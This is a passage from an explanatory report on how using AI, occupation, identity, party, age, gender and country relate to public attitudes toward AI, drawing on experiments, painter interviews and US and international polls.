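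Noy and Zhang's participants used GPT-3.5, an early model that could not look anything up and was unreliable on facts. Models have since become far more capable, and half an hour using one might leave people both more impressed and more alarmed. Few experiments have tested this so far.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) tested four kinds of AI assistance for online discussions, including a chat tool and suggestions. Participants rated statements about AI before and after the study. For one statement, none of the tools produced a statistically significant change, but the estimates were imprecise, and each tool's results were compatible with a shift of a quarter of a point in one direction or the other.

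*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) describes an eight-week trial of Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, at a US state's department of transportation. Staff rated its usefulness and their trust in it before and after the trial. They also received training, so the study can't separate the effect of using Copilot from the effect of the training. Eight weeks is also too short to tell whether a change would last.

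### When an algorithm assigns the work

In all these studies, people used AI to help with something. To study a different kind of experience, political scientists recruited American workers in February 2023 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. About 1,500 people completed all three stages of the experiment.

Workers first answered a survey about social issues, which included questions about whether a predictive algorithm should replace human officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and how to allocate food stamps. The researchers then offered each worker one further job, either cataloguing short texts for $1 or rating comments for $3. They described the rating job as suitable for people good at seeing the bigger picture.

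Three days later, each worker learned which job they had been given. The researchers told some that an algorithm had judged their suitability and others that a member of the hiring team had. The researchers had assigned both the job and the supposed decision maker at random, and the work was the same whatever the job's name and pay. Four to seven days later, workers answered the policy questions again, in a survey that appeared to come from a different employer.

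Workers with an algorithm as their boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into it than workers with a human boss. But the two groups had practically the same views on algorithms in public policy, whether or not they had got the better-paid job. At the end, 73% of those assigned by the algorithm correctly remembered this, and only 10% of those assigned by a person thought an algorithm had done it, so their views were not similar simply because workers had failed to notice the algorithm.

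A personal encounter with an algorithm had not changed the workers' opinions about policy, but what they read during the job did. Some had been randomly assigned to rate experts' comments about AI's benefits, some to rate comments about its dangers, and the rest to rate comments about fashion. Days later, those who had read the eight short comments about the benefits of AI in general were more supportive of algorithms in public policy than those who had read about fashion. For example, support for using them to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction was 12 percentage points higher.

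One possible reason is that people saw no connection between their own experience and the policies. A worker who loses a $2 bonus to an algorithm learns something about that employer, but not much about whether algorithms should decide on parole. An experience closer to the policy, such as being refused a visa by an algorithm, might have more influence. Another possibility is that people judge such policies by their effects on society rather than by their own experience.

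### Using a tool and being subject to one

Someone who uses ChatGPT for an email decides when to open it, what to ask and whether to keep the answer, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers could only accept the algorithm's decision or leave. Dutton and Jackson's definitions of an opportunity and a threat differ partly in how much control a person has, so the two experiences could easily lead to different views of the same technology.

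Americans distinguish between using AI and being supervised by it. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 51% had used AI to research a topic they were curious about. But only 15% would be willing to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 80% would be unwilling.

If the administrator uses the publisher's assistant to draft the minutes, he can correct its mistakes and take the credit for finishing early. But if the office manager uses the same assistant to allocate the administrator's tasks and count how many he completes, he may resent it even if it is good at the job.

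Surveys usually count people as "using AI" only if they operate a tool themselves. If a program has rejected a job applicant's CV but she has never opened a chatbot, a survey will record her as a non-user. The favourable views of "users" therefore come from people who chose to open a tool, or at least had some say over what to do with it, and don't show how people feel when someone else uses AI on them.

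The British experiment and the one on Mechanical Turk differed in more than whether people used AI or were subject to it. Haslberger and colleagues asked for general opinions of AI a few minutes after the tasks, while the Mechanical Turk workers gave their views on particular government decisions several days later. A fairer comparison would randomly assign people to use an AI system or take instructions from it, then ask both groups the same questions at the same time.

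### People who know less may be keener to use AI

Using AI might also change people's views by teaching them how it works. Many people expect this knowledge to make AI more attractive. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users, whether people who know more about AI want to use it more. In each group, between 64% and 74% said yes. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose the customers who knew more about AI.

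In seven studies, Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were usually more inclined to use it. They measured knowledge of AI, or AI literacy, mostly with multiple-choice tests. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how much they would rely on a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it at all to handing in its text unchanged. Ratings were about half a point lower for every ten extra questions a student got right. In another study, people who scored lower on a literacy test reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

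Tully and colleagues explain the link by arguing that people who don't understand how AI works are more likely to find it magical. A program that predicts which jokes people will find funny seems to have a sense of humour if you don't know that it is matching patterns in data. If this is right, the link should disappear or reverse for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculation. In their final study, with 1,006 people, it did reverse. People who knew less about AI were keener than others to have it do tasks that seem distinctively human, but less keen to have it do other tasks.

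The people who knew less were also more afraid of AI's impact on humanity and thought AI less capable, yet they were more interested in using it. Their less favourable views on these points fit with the survey of trainee teachers, in which greater knowledge went with more positive attitudes. Their greater interest in using AI despite these views is another reason to keep a person's attitude to AI separate from their willingness to use it. It also complicates the selection effect, because the people who take up AI most readily may include some of those who fear it most.

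Nobody randomly assigned people to know more or less about AI in these studies, so something else about the less knowledgeable groups, such as inattention, may explain their interest. People who click through a survey carelessly will do badly on a test, and their other answers will tend towards the middle of the scale. That would make them look more interested than others in uses of AI that most people reject, and less interested in uses that most people welcome. In the student study, 42% of participants failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, although the result held when Tully and colleagues excluded them.

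If a sense of magic attracts people to AI, it may fade with use. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) notes that marketing based on AI's "magic" may lead customers to overestimate what it can do.

The pattern is different again when people rate their own knowledge of AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how much they felt they knew about AI and, in separate questions, how excited and how concerned they were about it. The table gives the percentage of each group who chose the answers shown.

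| How much people say they know | Very or somewhat excited | Not excited at all | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 44 | 36 | 50 |
| A good amount | 44 | 24 | 39 |
| Just some | 37 | 28 | 35 |
| Hardly anything | 12 | 54 | 31 |

People who say they know a great deal about AI don't all view it the same way. They are far more likely to be excited than those who say they know hardly anything, but they are also the most likely to be very concerned, and over a third are not excited at all. They make up only 14% of the sample, and some may think they know more than they do.

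### Why opinion can fall while use rises

In the United States, opinion of AI has got worse as its use has spread. It should have improved if using AI made people like it and nothing else changed. Between April 2025 and March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of Americans who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, while the share who expected more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%. The share with no opinion fell by seven points, so part of the rise in pessimism may come from people who had not made up their minds in 2025.

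In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The recent rise was sharpest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%. Young adults are also the most likely to say they know a lot about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 64% of the youngest generation said they knew a great deal or a good amount, compared with 29% of baby boomers.

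None of this proves that using AI makes people see it less favourably. Users can remain more positive than non-users while both groups become more negative.

| | Users as share of population | Positive among users | Positive among non-users | Positive overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 30% | 40% | 20% | 26% |
| Second survey | 50% | 28% | 8% | 18% |

The overall figure is an average of users and non-users, weighted by the size of each group. It is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 20 = 26 in the first survey and 0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 8 = 18 in the second. Use has risen by 20 percentage points and overall opinion has fallen by 8 points, yet users are 20 points more positive than non-users in both surveys.

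Suppose first that the gap is entirely an effect of use, so that taking up AI makes a person 20 points more likely to be positive about it. An extra fifth of the population has taken it up, which on its own would have raised the overall figure by 0.2 × 20, or 4 points, from 26% to 30%. Since the figure fell to 18%, something else must have lowered opinion by 12 points among users and non-users alike, and the spread of AI reduced the overall fall to 8 points.

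Now suppose that using AI has no effect on anyone's view of it and the gap comes entirely from selection. In a town of 100 people, 12 of the 30 users and 14 of the 70 non-users are positive at first. Then 20 non-users start using AI, 6 of whom are positive, which makes these newcomers keener than the average non-user but less keen than the average user. Now 18 of the 50 users (36%) and 8 of the 50 non-users (16%) are positive. The positive share has fallen by 4 points in both groups, although nobody has changed their mind and the town still has 26 positive people. If the share then falls by another 8 points in each group, the figures become 28% and 8%, as in the table.

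The two accounts produce the same survey results. If the first is right, opinion would have fallen further without the spread of AI. The second implies that the spread of AI made no difference to opinion, and that part of the apparent decline in users' opinion comes from more reluctant people becoming users. Reluctant users probably are becoming more common, as employers and colleges come to expect people to work with AI.

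Polls that use a new sample each time can't distinguish between these accounts. A survey of the same people over time could compare those who started using AI between two rounds with those who held similar views in the first round but didn't start using it. If the new users' opinions of AI fell less than the others', that would be evidence that using AI improves people's opinion of it, even when opinion in general is falling.

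## Occupation, party and other identities

Two people can use the same AI tool for the same amount of time and come to opposite views of it because it does work that one of them is proud of and the other would gladly give up. This kind of explanation is based on identity, meaning who a person takes themselves to be, such as an illustrator, a mother, a Democrat or a Texan.

People in the same demographic category can differ in how strongly they identify with it. Two survey respondents may both be illustrators, but one may consider being an artist central to who she is, while the other draws for the salary and identifies more with his choir. If illustrators are more negative about AI than accountants, identity may be the reason, but so may pay, workload or what illustrators read online.

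Material interest is especially hard to separate from identity because most people earn their living from the work that defines them. If the textbook publisher guaranteed the illustrator and the administrator their salaries until retirement but gave all the drawing and scheduling to the AI assistant, the administrator might be relieved, since he feared for his income. The illustrator might still object because nobody would need her to draw any more. Her objection would come from identity threat, the sense that something may harm the value of an identity, its meaning or one's ability to act on it.

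### Worth, meaning and practice

That definition comes from the management researcher Jennifer Petriglieri, who wrote of "potential harm to the value, meanings, or enactment of an identity". AI could harm the illustrator's identity in all three ways. Her identity would lose value if readers assumed that a machine had made her pictures and friends asked why she needed a week for one. Its meaning would change if "illustrator" came to describe someone who picks the best of twenty generated images, even if the public admired illustrators as much as ever. And she would no longer enact it if she spent her days correcting the hands in generated pictures instead of drawing.

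George, Strauss, Mell and Vough argued in 2023 that a person can experience any one of these without the others. Yang therefore modelled them separately in *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* (2026). Yang recruited full-time employees through WeChat and other social media and surveyed them three times, four weeks apart; 443 people gave usable answers. In the first survey, participants reported how likely AI was to replace their occupation and how bad that would be for them. The second covered the three forms of threat, and the third covered withdrawal, such as putting in less effort than one could or thinking of leaving. The table shows how Yang measured each form and how strongly it correlated with the other answers.

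| Form of threat | What Yang measured | Sample statement | Correlation with perceived risk of replacement | Correlation with withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | Professional identity | "I know who I am, professionally and in my career" | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| Meaning | Meaningfulness of work | "The work I do is meaningful to me" | −0.24 | −0.65 |
| Practice | Job insecurity | "It is very likely that I will soon lose my job" | 0.64 | 0.50 |

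Employees who thought AI might replace their occupation were much more worried about losing their jobs, but only slightly less attached to their profession. The perceived risk of replacement accounted for about 41% of the variation in job insecurity, 6% in meaningfulness and 4% in professional identity.

The strongest of these links may have little to do with identity. Yang treats job insecurity as a threat to practice because people who lose their jobs can no longer do the work that expresses who they are. But they also lose their salaries, which would be reason enough for the administrator to agree with the sample statement. The measure of worth has a different problem. The machine-made picture hurts the illustrator because she has a clear sense of who she is professionally. She would score high on professional identity, so under Yang's model she would count as less threatened than a colleague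 who never cared much about the job.

When Yang put all three measures into one model, each was linked to withdrawal independently of the other two. Meaningfulness had the strongest link (−0.35), and the coefficient for job insecurity was 0.21. The coefficient for professional identity is −0.28 in the article's text but −0.15 in its table, so its size is uncertain. Among employees who were equally worried about their jobs, those who found their work less meaningful withdrew more. This is the study's best evidence that identity matters as well as money. But people who find their work pointless may put in less effort regardless of AI, and because Yang measured meaningfulness only once, the study can't show that fear of AI had reduced it.

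Among employees who doubted that they could master new technology, those who saw a higher risk of being replaced found their work less meaningful. There was no reliable link among confident employees, as Lazarus and Folkman's theory would suggest.

### Seventeen painters over five years

*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* follows people whose identity and income depend on a skill that AI can now imitate. In 2021 the researchers recruited 17 Chinese digital painters, aged 19 to 34, through social media. Eleven were professionals, working for game studios, publishers and design firms, and six were hobbyists. Every year until 2025, the painters rated twelve statements from 0 to 10 and gave an interview of up to an hour.

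Their average agreement that they had a positive attitude to using AI in creative work fell from 2.18 in 2021 to 1.20 in 2022, then rose steeply, reaching 7.57 in 2025. The table shows the years of steepest change.

| Statement (shortened) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a positive attitude to using AI in creative work | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 |
| AI can reproduce some artistic style or expression | 0.33 | 2.73 | 6.43 |
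| AI may make artworks more alike | 7.40 | 5.13 | 2.57 |
| Copyright and authorship need clarifying | 8.40 | 9.07 | 9.57 |

As AI-generated pictures spread through art forums in 2022, many complaints were about identity. One painter said that calling such pictures creative "feels like an insult to years of training". Another asked what her signature meant if people could no longer tell the difference. In 2025, a third person said "I have no meaning anymore" because AI could do everything. All three were hobbyists, so their remarks are better evidence of identity threat than similar remarks from professionals, whose distress might be about money.

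Identity threat doesn't easily explain why attitudes improved, though. If painters feel threatened when AI imitates their work, they should feel more threatened as the imitation gets better, yet they grew more positive about AI over the same years that they came to think it could reproduce artistic style. They may have protected their identities by redefining which part of a picture was theirs. One always drew the character's face herself, and another sketched by hand, let AI do the colouring and then corrected the result. But this kind of adjustment appeared mainly in the 2025 interviews, after attitudes had already improved.

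Income fits the timing better. By 2023 and 2024, colleagues and clients expected painters to use AI, and one painter said he had no choice but to use it, even though he disliked AI art. In 2025, professionals were also more favourable than hobbyists, with average scores of about 8 and 6. This suggests that AI's usefulness for paid work outweighed the fear of losing that work.

However, the comparison includes only five professionals and three hobbyists, chosen partly because their status had stayed the same. Three of the original eleven professionals were no longer working as professionals in 2023, and only one of them had found such work again by 2024. Leaving them out makes professionals look more secure than they were. In 2025, five painters reported lower pay, fewer openings or unemployment. One had gone from producing one game drawing a week to three a day, with hardly any change in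 salary. The group still viewed using AI favorably, so painters can welcome AI as a tool even when it harms their job market.

Even if the painters who left the study hated AI, their leaving can't account for the rise in the average from 2.18. The researchers write that 13 people remained at the end, but their list of participants shows 14, whose scores for 2025 add up to about 106. If the three missing painters had all given AI a zero, the average for the full 17 would have been 106/17, or 6.2. With 13 remaining and four zeros, it would have been 5.8.

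Better tools and pressure at work are probably the main reasons attitudes changed, but all the painters experienced both at once, and there was no comparison group. Identity seems to explain more about which objections persisted. Concern about copyright and authorship never fell, even when the painters were most enthusiastic about AI.

### Jobs that AI supplements

AI took over part of the work the painters considered their own, while in other occupations it mostly helps with surrounding tasks. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people tend to support AI that adds to human abilities, for example in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical of AI that seems to replace human judgment.

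In some occupations, such as medicine, many people expect to stay in charge. In a 2021 survey at a university in Cyprus, described by Biały and colleagues, more than three quarters of medical students and of teaching staff wanted AI and robotics in the curriculum. Almost 60% of the students and 48% of the staff thought the doctor's opinion should prevail if the doctor and the AI disagreed. The drawback they named most often was that medicine would become less human. They seem to have welcomed AI on the condition that doctors would still make decisions and care for patients, which many doctors would say define their job.

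Radiologists are in a less comfortable position, because reading images is the core of their work. A 2019 review found that their views of AI ranged from enthusiasm to anxiety and fear of losing their jobs. A survey of the games industry by Sikorski and others, cited in the painters' study, found especially negative views among students and specialised artists. Specialists may identify more strongly with one skill, but they also have fewer other tasks to fall back on if a machine can do it.

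Doctors' incomes are fairly secure too, so comparing doctors with painters can't separate the effect of identity from the effect of money. It would help to compare people whose incomes are equally secure but whose work means different things to them.

Whether AI supplements a job also depends on the employer. The painter who produced three drawings a day still had a job, which AI supplemented. But if everyone in a studio draws that fast, the studio may need fewer painters. The same tool could then let a senior artist keep the tasks she values while leaving a junior artist without work.

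Exposure to AI at work doesn't predict worry in any simple way. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 16% of American workers did at least some of their work with AI in October 2024, and that the share was higher among those with a degree. Yet people with lower incomes, who are less likely to have a degree, tend to worry more. YouGov (2026) found that 56% of Americans with family incomes under $50,000 were worried in May 2026 about AI replacing jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. Even a small risk of unemployment is more threatening to a family without savings.

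Workers' worries about AI aren't only financial either. In the October 2024 survey, 52% were worried about future uses of AI in the workplace, but only 32% expected fewer job opportunities for themselves, so at least a fifth were worried without expecting their own opportunities to shrink. Some may have feared for the meaning of their work or for their colleagues.

### How the parties changed places

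In the United States, Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats, but this has reversed within five years. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties were level by June 2025. A year later, Democrats were more concerned, by 56% to 49%, according to Pew figures quoted by Roser.

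| Year | Democrats more concerned than excited (%) | Republicans more concerned than excited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | about 46 |
| 2023 | 46 | 59 |
| 2025 | 51 | 50 |
| 2026 | 56 | 49 |

The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate from the 15-point gap. The 2023 figure is derived from the nine-point fall in Republican concern since then, reported by Pew Research Center (2025). The margin of error for the whole 2026 sample is 1.8 points, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The margin is wider for each party, but a seven-point gap is still probably too large to be due to chance.

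The gap between the parties is larger on other questions. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Only people with strong worries choose "very serious", whereas Pew also counts mildly worried people if they are even less excited. YouGov also surveys people who have signed up online, so its samples may include a higher share of keen partisans than Pew's.

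### Is there a conservative or liberal temperament towards AI?

Stable differences in temperament can't by themselves explain why Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats in 2021 but less in 2026. A familiar theory in political psychology holds that conservatives are more sensitive to threats and less comfortable with change, which would fit the 2021 result. One could explain the 2026 result just as easily by arguing that liberals are by temperament suspicious of big companies and inequality.

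YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares people by ideology instead of party. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026, this had risen to 61% of liberals but was 44% of conservatives. This change is hard to explain if fear of AI comes directly from a conservative temperament, because conservatives should then have remained more concerned than liberals.

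The theory has two possible defences. The first, which is unlikely, is that people changed party rather than their minds about AI. Suppose that 59 of 100 Republicans and 46 of 100 Democrats were concerned in 2023. If ten concerned Republicans and ten unconcerned Democrats then switched parties, 49 Republicans and 56 Democrats would be concerned, as in Pew's 2026 survey. But a tenth of each party would have had to switch in three years, and all the switchers would have had to be concerned Republicans or unconcerned Democrats.

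The other, more plausible defence is that temperament may be stable while AI has changed. Someone who has always distrusted powerful companies had less reason to worry about speech recognition in 2021 than about the AI companies of 2026. On this view, temperament affects which features of AI alarm a person, and whether they see AI as a threat depends on which features are prominent at the time. But unless the theory predicts which features will alarm whom, it can fit any result and so can't be tested.

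### Party cues or changed events

People may also take their view of AI from their party. A party cue is a signal from politicians about where "people like us" stand, and it saves voters the trouble of studying the subject. President Donald Trump, a Republican, has opposed slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). His support for AI may have made Republicans less worried about it and Democrats more worried.

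The timing supports this only in part, because more than half of the total rise in concern among Democrats came before Trump returned to office. Between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats and about 13 among Republicans. That looks like a reaction to events that everyone experienced, such as the release of ChatGPT. The parties moved apart only after 2023, when concern rose another 10 points among Democrats and fell 10 among Republicans. Shared events can't explain that split unless the two parties interpreted them differently.

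Even the later divergence could have arisen without voters copying their leaders. A Democrat who distrusts the Trump administration may think AI has become more dangerous now that this administration is responsible for regulating it. The Washington Times (2026) cites a Pew finding that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 36% of Democrats. But Pew had already found a wide gap in trust in 2025, when the parties were equally concerned about AI, so concern must depend on more than trust in regulation.

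If party cues were very powerful, far fewer Republicans would be worried about AI. In 2026, 49% were more concerned than excited, and only about one in ten were more excited than concerned, despite Trump's position. An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, with concern in both parties. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Few respondents thought that either party had an advantage on the issue, and voters who don't associate AI with one party have no clear cue to follow.

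Party is also a poor guide to what any one person thinks. In Pew's 2026 figures, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans are more concerned than excited. In a group with equal numbers of each, guessing that every Democrat is more concerned than excited and that no Republican is would be right 53.5% of the time. Guessing that everyone is more concerned than excited would be right 52.5% of the time.

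### Why young Americans became more worried

Since 2023, concern has risen faster among young adults than in either party. The table shows the percentage in each age group who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
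| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

In 2024, people under 30 were 20 points less likely to be concerned than those aged 65 and over. Two years later the gap was four points. Concern among people under 30 rose by 16 points in that time, and many of them must have changed their minds, because turnover in the age group is too small to explain the rise. The group covers twelve years, so about 15% of its members turned 30 and were replaced by teenagers between the two surveys. Even if none of those who left had been concerned and all the newcomers were, concern would have risen by about 15 points.

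Risk tolerance doesn't explain this, because a stable trait can't change that much in two years. Lack of experience doesn't either, since young adults were already among the keenest chatbot users.

Young adults' job prospects are a more likely explanation. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, a larger rise than in any other age group. Young people are often looking for their first job or have just found one, so they would be among the first to suffer if companies hired fewer beginners. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were worried that AI would replace jobs they rely on.

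Many also think that the losses have begun. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they know had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes that research points to a smaller share of actual job losses, but both can be true because many people may know the same person who lost a job. If one person in 300 had lost a job this way and everybody knew 100 people, about 28% would know at least one person who had.

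Young adults' pessimism goes beyond jobs. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that they have also become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI will do for patients' health. Fear of unemployment doesn't obviously explain that. Worry about jobs may have spread into a bad feeling about AI in general, as the affect heuristic would suggest, or young people may have other reasons.

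One of those reasons may be identity. A student who wants to become an illustrator has no salary to lose, but AI could still threaten her sense of who she will become. Pew's earlier work found that adults under 30 largely expect AI to make creativity and connection with others harder to find. Most of them use chatbots, but they are as likely to say the tools hurt their own creativity as help it. These concerns resemble the painters' worries about meaning, but Pew did not ask how much creativity matters to respondents' sense of who they are.

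Party accounts for little of the rise in young adults' concern about AI since 2023. Nationally, concern rose 10 points among Democrats and fell 10 points among Republicans over that period. If 60% of young adults leaned Democratic and 40% Republican, and each group had followed its party's trend, young adults' concern would have risen by 2 points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) rather than the actual 13.

### Women and men

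Evidence on gender is mixed. Some studies reviewed by Biały and colleagues found hardly any difference, while in others men were more optimistic and women were more concerned about ethics and safety. Rafe and Das's model adjusted for background and use of generative AI, and women were still more negative than men, so these factors can't fully explain the gap.

Women may be warier of AI than men because they are, on average, less willing to take risks. If so, the gap should shrink when a survey describes an AI system whose effects are certain. Women's jobs may also be more exposed to AI, since women hold most office-support jobs in many countries and software can do much of that work. If that explains the gap, it should shrink among men and women who do the same job. If identity is the reason, the gap should be widest among people to whom being a woman or a man matters most, but general surveys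 of AI rarely ask how much it matters to them.

Women aren't always more wary of AI than men, so it would be a mistake to treat wariness as a fixed part of being a woman. Among the employees in Yang's study, women saw slightly less risk of being replaced than men did (a correlation of 0.12 in magnitude) and were slightly more confident about mastering new technology.

### Differences between countries

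Americans are unusually worried about AI. In 2025, half were more concerned than excited, and *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. National pride is a poor explanation, since American companies make many of the leading AI systems and pride in them should reduce worry.

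A comparison by Rice (2025), summarised in a review by Biały and colleagues, found the most support for AI in India (84.5%), Singapore (82.7%) and Taiwan (80.1%), and the least in France (43.4%), the Czech Republic (53.0%) and Poland (53.9%). The review links high support to trust in institutions and optimism about technology, and low support to distrust, economic insecurity and ethical concerns. The link with trust also appeared within Taiwan, where people who had more confidence in the government and in companies were more willing to accept AI. The comparison between countries couldn't show this on its own, because a pattern across countries might not hold among the people in any one of them.

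Trust is a plausible cause because few people can inspect an AI system themselves, so they have to rely on whoever builds, regulates or operates it. In a German survey, most respondents were more willing to share their health data with public institutions than with private companies. British participants in a study of AI in childbirth trusted universities and the National Health Service more than companies to develop AI.

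A culture's attitude to uncertainty may also matter. People in countries that dislike uncertainty, such as Poland, France and Italy, are more likely to demand strict regulation of AI. But people can want strict rules and still be enthusiastic about what AI could do under them, so this is weaker evidence about whether they see AI as a threat.

People's experience of economic change may also explain some of the differences between countries. In India and Nigeria, people often associate AI with modernisation and progress, particularly in health care and education. Someone who has seen mobile phones bring banking to a village has good reason to expect gains from the next technology, while a worker in a French town that lost its factory to automation has reason to expect losses. Some of the differences may also come from the samples, as in the small German–Chinese comparison.

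People can have high hopes for AI and still worry about work. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 37 countries that found pessimism about jobs and inequality alongside a mix of concern and excitement. People in two countries may therefore make similar forecasts about employment and still feel differently about AI, perhaps because they expect different things from their governments if the jobs disappear.

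An election could help researchers separate the effects of trust in government and national culture on worry about AI. Trust in a government can change within months, while a country's attitude to uncertainty changes much more slowly. If researchers surveyed the same people before and after a change of government, and those whose trust in government rose also became less worried about AI, culture could not explain the difference. The researchers would still need to check whether these people trusted the new government's regulators or had simply adopted its opinion of AI.

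## Useful to me, harmful to society: job loss, deepfakes and corporate power

Views of AI differ between occupations, parties and countries, but one person can also hold opposing views of it. The illustrator at the textbook publisher expects the AI assistant to take over resizing and background fills, but she also expects publishers to hire fewer beginners once each illustrator can finish more pages. She would therefore call AI an opportunity if a pollster asked what it will do for her, and a threat if the question were about society.

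Her answer about society is sociotropic, meaning that it concerns effects on society as a whole. Political scientists call voters sociotropic when they judge a government by the national economy rather than their own finances. These voters may still be self-interested, since they may expect a weak economy to hurt them eventually.

### The same people, two questions

In its February 2026 survey about first associations, Pew also asked Americans how AI would affect society and them personally over the next 20 years. For society, 40% expected a negative effect and 16% a positive one, while for themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

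The table shows each group's balance of opinion, which is the percentage who expect a positive effect minus the percentage who expect a negative one.

| Group | Effect on society | Effect on oneself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | −24 | −8 | 16 |
| Men | −14 | +2 | 16 |
| Women | −32 | −16 | 16 |
| Under 30 | −34 | −17 | 17 |
| 65 and over | −20 | −11 | 9 |
| Lower income | −26 | −15 | 11 |
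| Upper income | −10 | +10 | 20 |
| Republicans | −18 | −4 | 14 |
| Democrats | −29 | −12 | 17 |

Every group was more hopeful about its own future with AI than about society's. Asking about society instead of people's own futures made the balance of opinion 16 points more negative, which is more than the gap between the parties on either question and almost as much as the gap between men and women. Women were about as negative about their own future as men were about society's.

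At least 13% of people answered differently about themselves than about society, since the positive share was 7 points higher and the "not sure" share 6 points higher when people were asked about themselves. The true figure is probably higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Still, a majority may have answered both questions the same way, so a person's general attitude to AI matters too.

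Other pollsters have found a similar gap. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll with *The Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Respondents were evenly split on whether it was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. Even on the personal question, more people called AI extremely bad (15%) than extremely good (3%).

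One exception is a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, which found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Those answers are about as gloomy as many answers about AI's effect on society. Americans are therefore not always relaxed about AI's effect on themselves, though the word "harm" may bring scams and accidents to mind more readily than "bad for you" does.

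Many people who use AI also worry about it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in August 2026, as did 48% of those who use it every day.

### Jobs: fewer for others, but probably not mine

Job loss is one of the most common fears about AI. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 65% expected a decrease, though its question had no option for people who were unsure.

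Workers are much less worried about their own jobs than about the job market as a whole. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 70% of Americans thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Both figures had risen within a year, from 56% and 21%. Among workers alone, 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer opportunities, so at least four in ten workers must have expected AI to shrink the job market without being concerned about their own job. In the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT did not change people's average fear of losing their jobs.

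These answers can all be correct. Suppose AI eliminates 10 of the 100 jobs in a town. All 100 workers would be right to forecast fewer jobs, and 90 would be right to think their own job was safe. To show that workers are too optimistic, a researcher would need to compare how likely they think they are to lose their jobs with how many of them later do.

Employment figures also suggest that people who already have jobs may be safer than those looking for one. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by two research groups, RAISE US, which former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found, and the Burning Glass Institute. The report's researchers estimated that the United States would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 trend. It has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5%. White-collar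 employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

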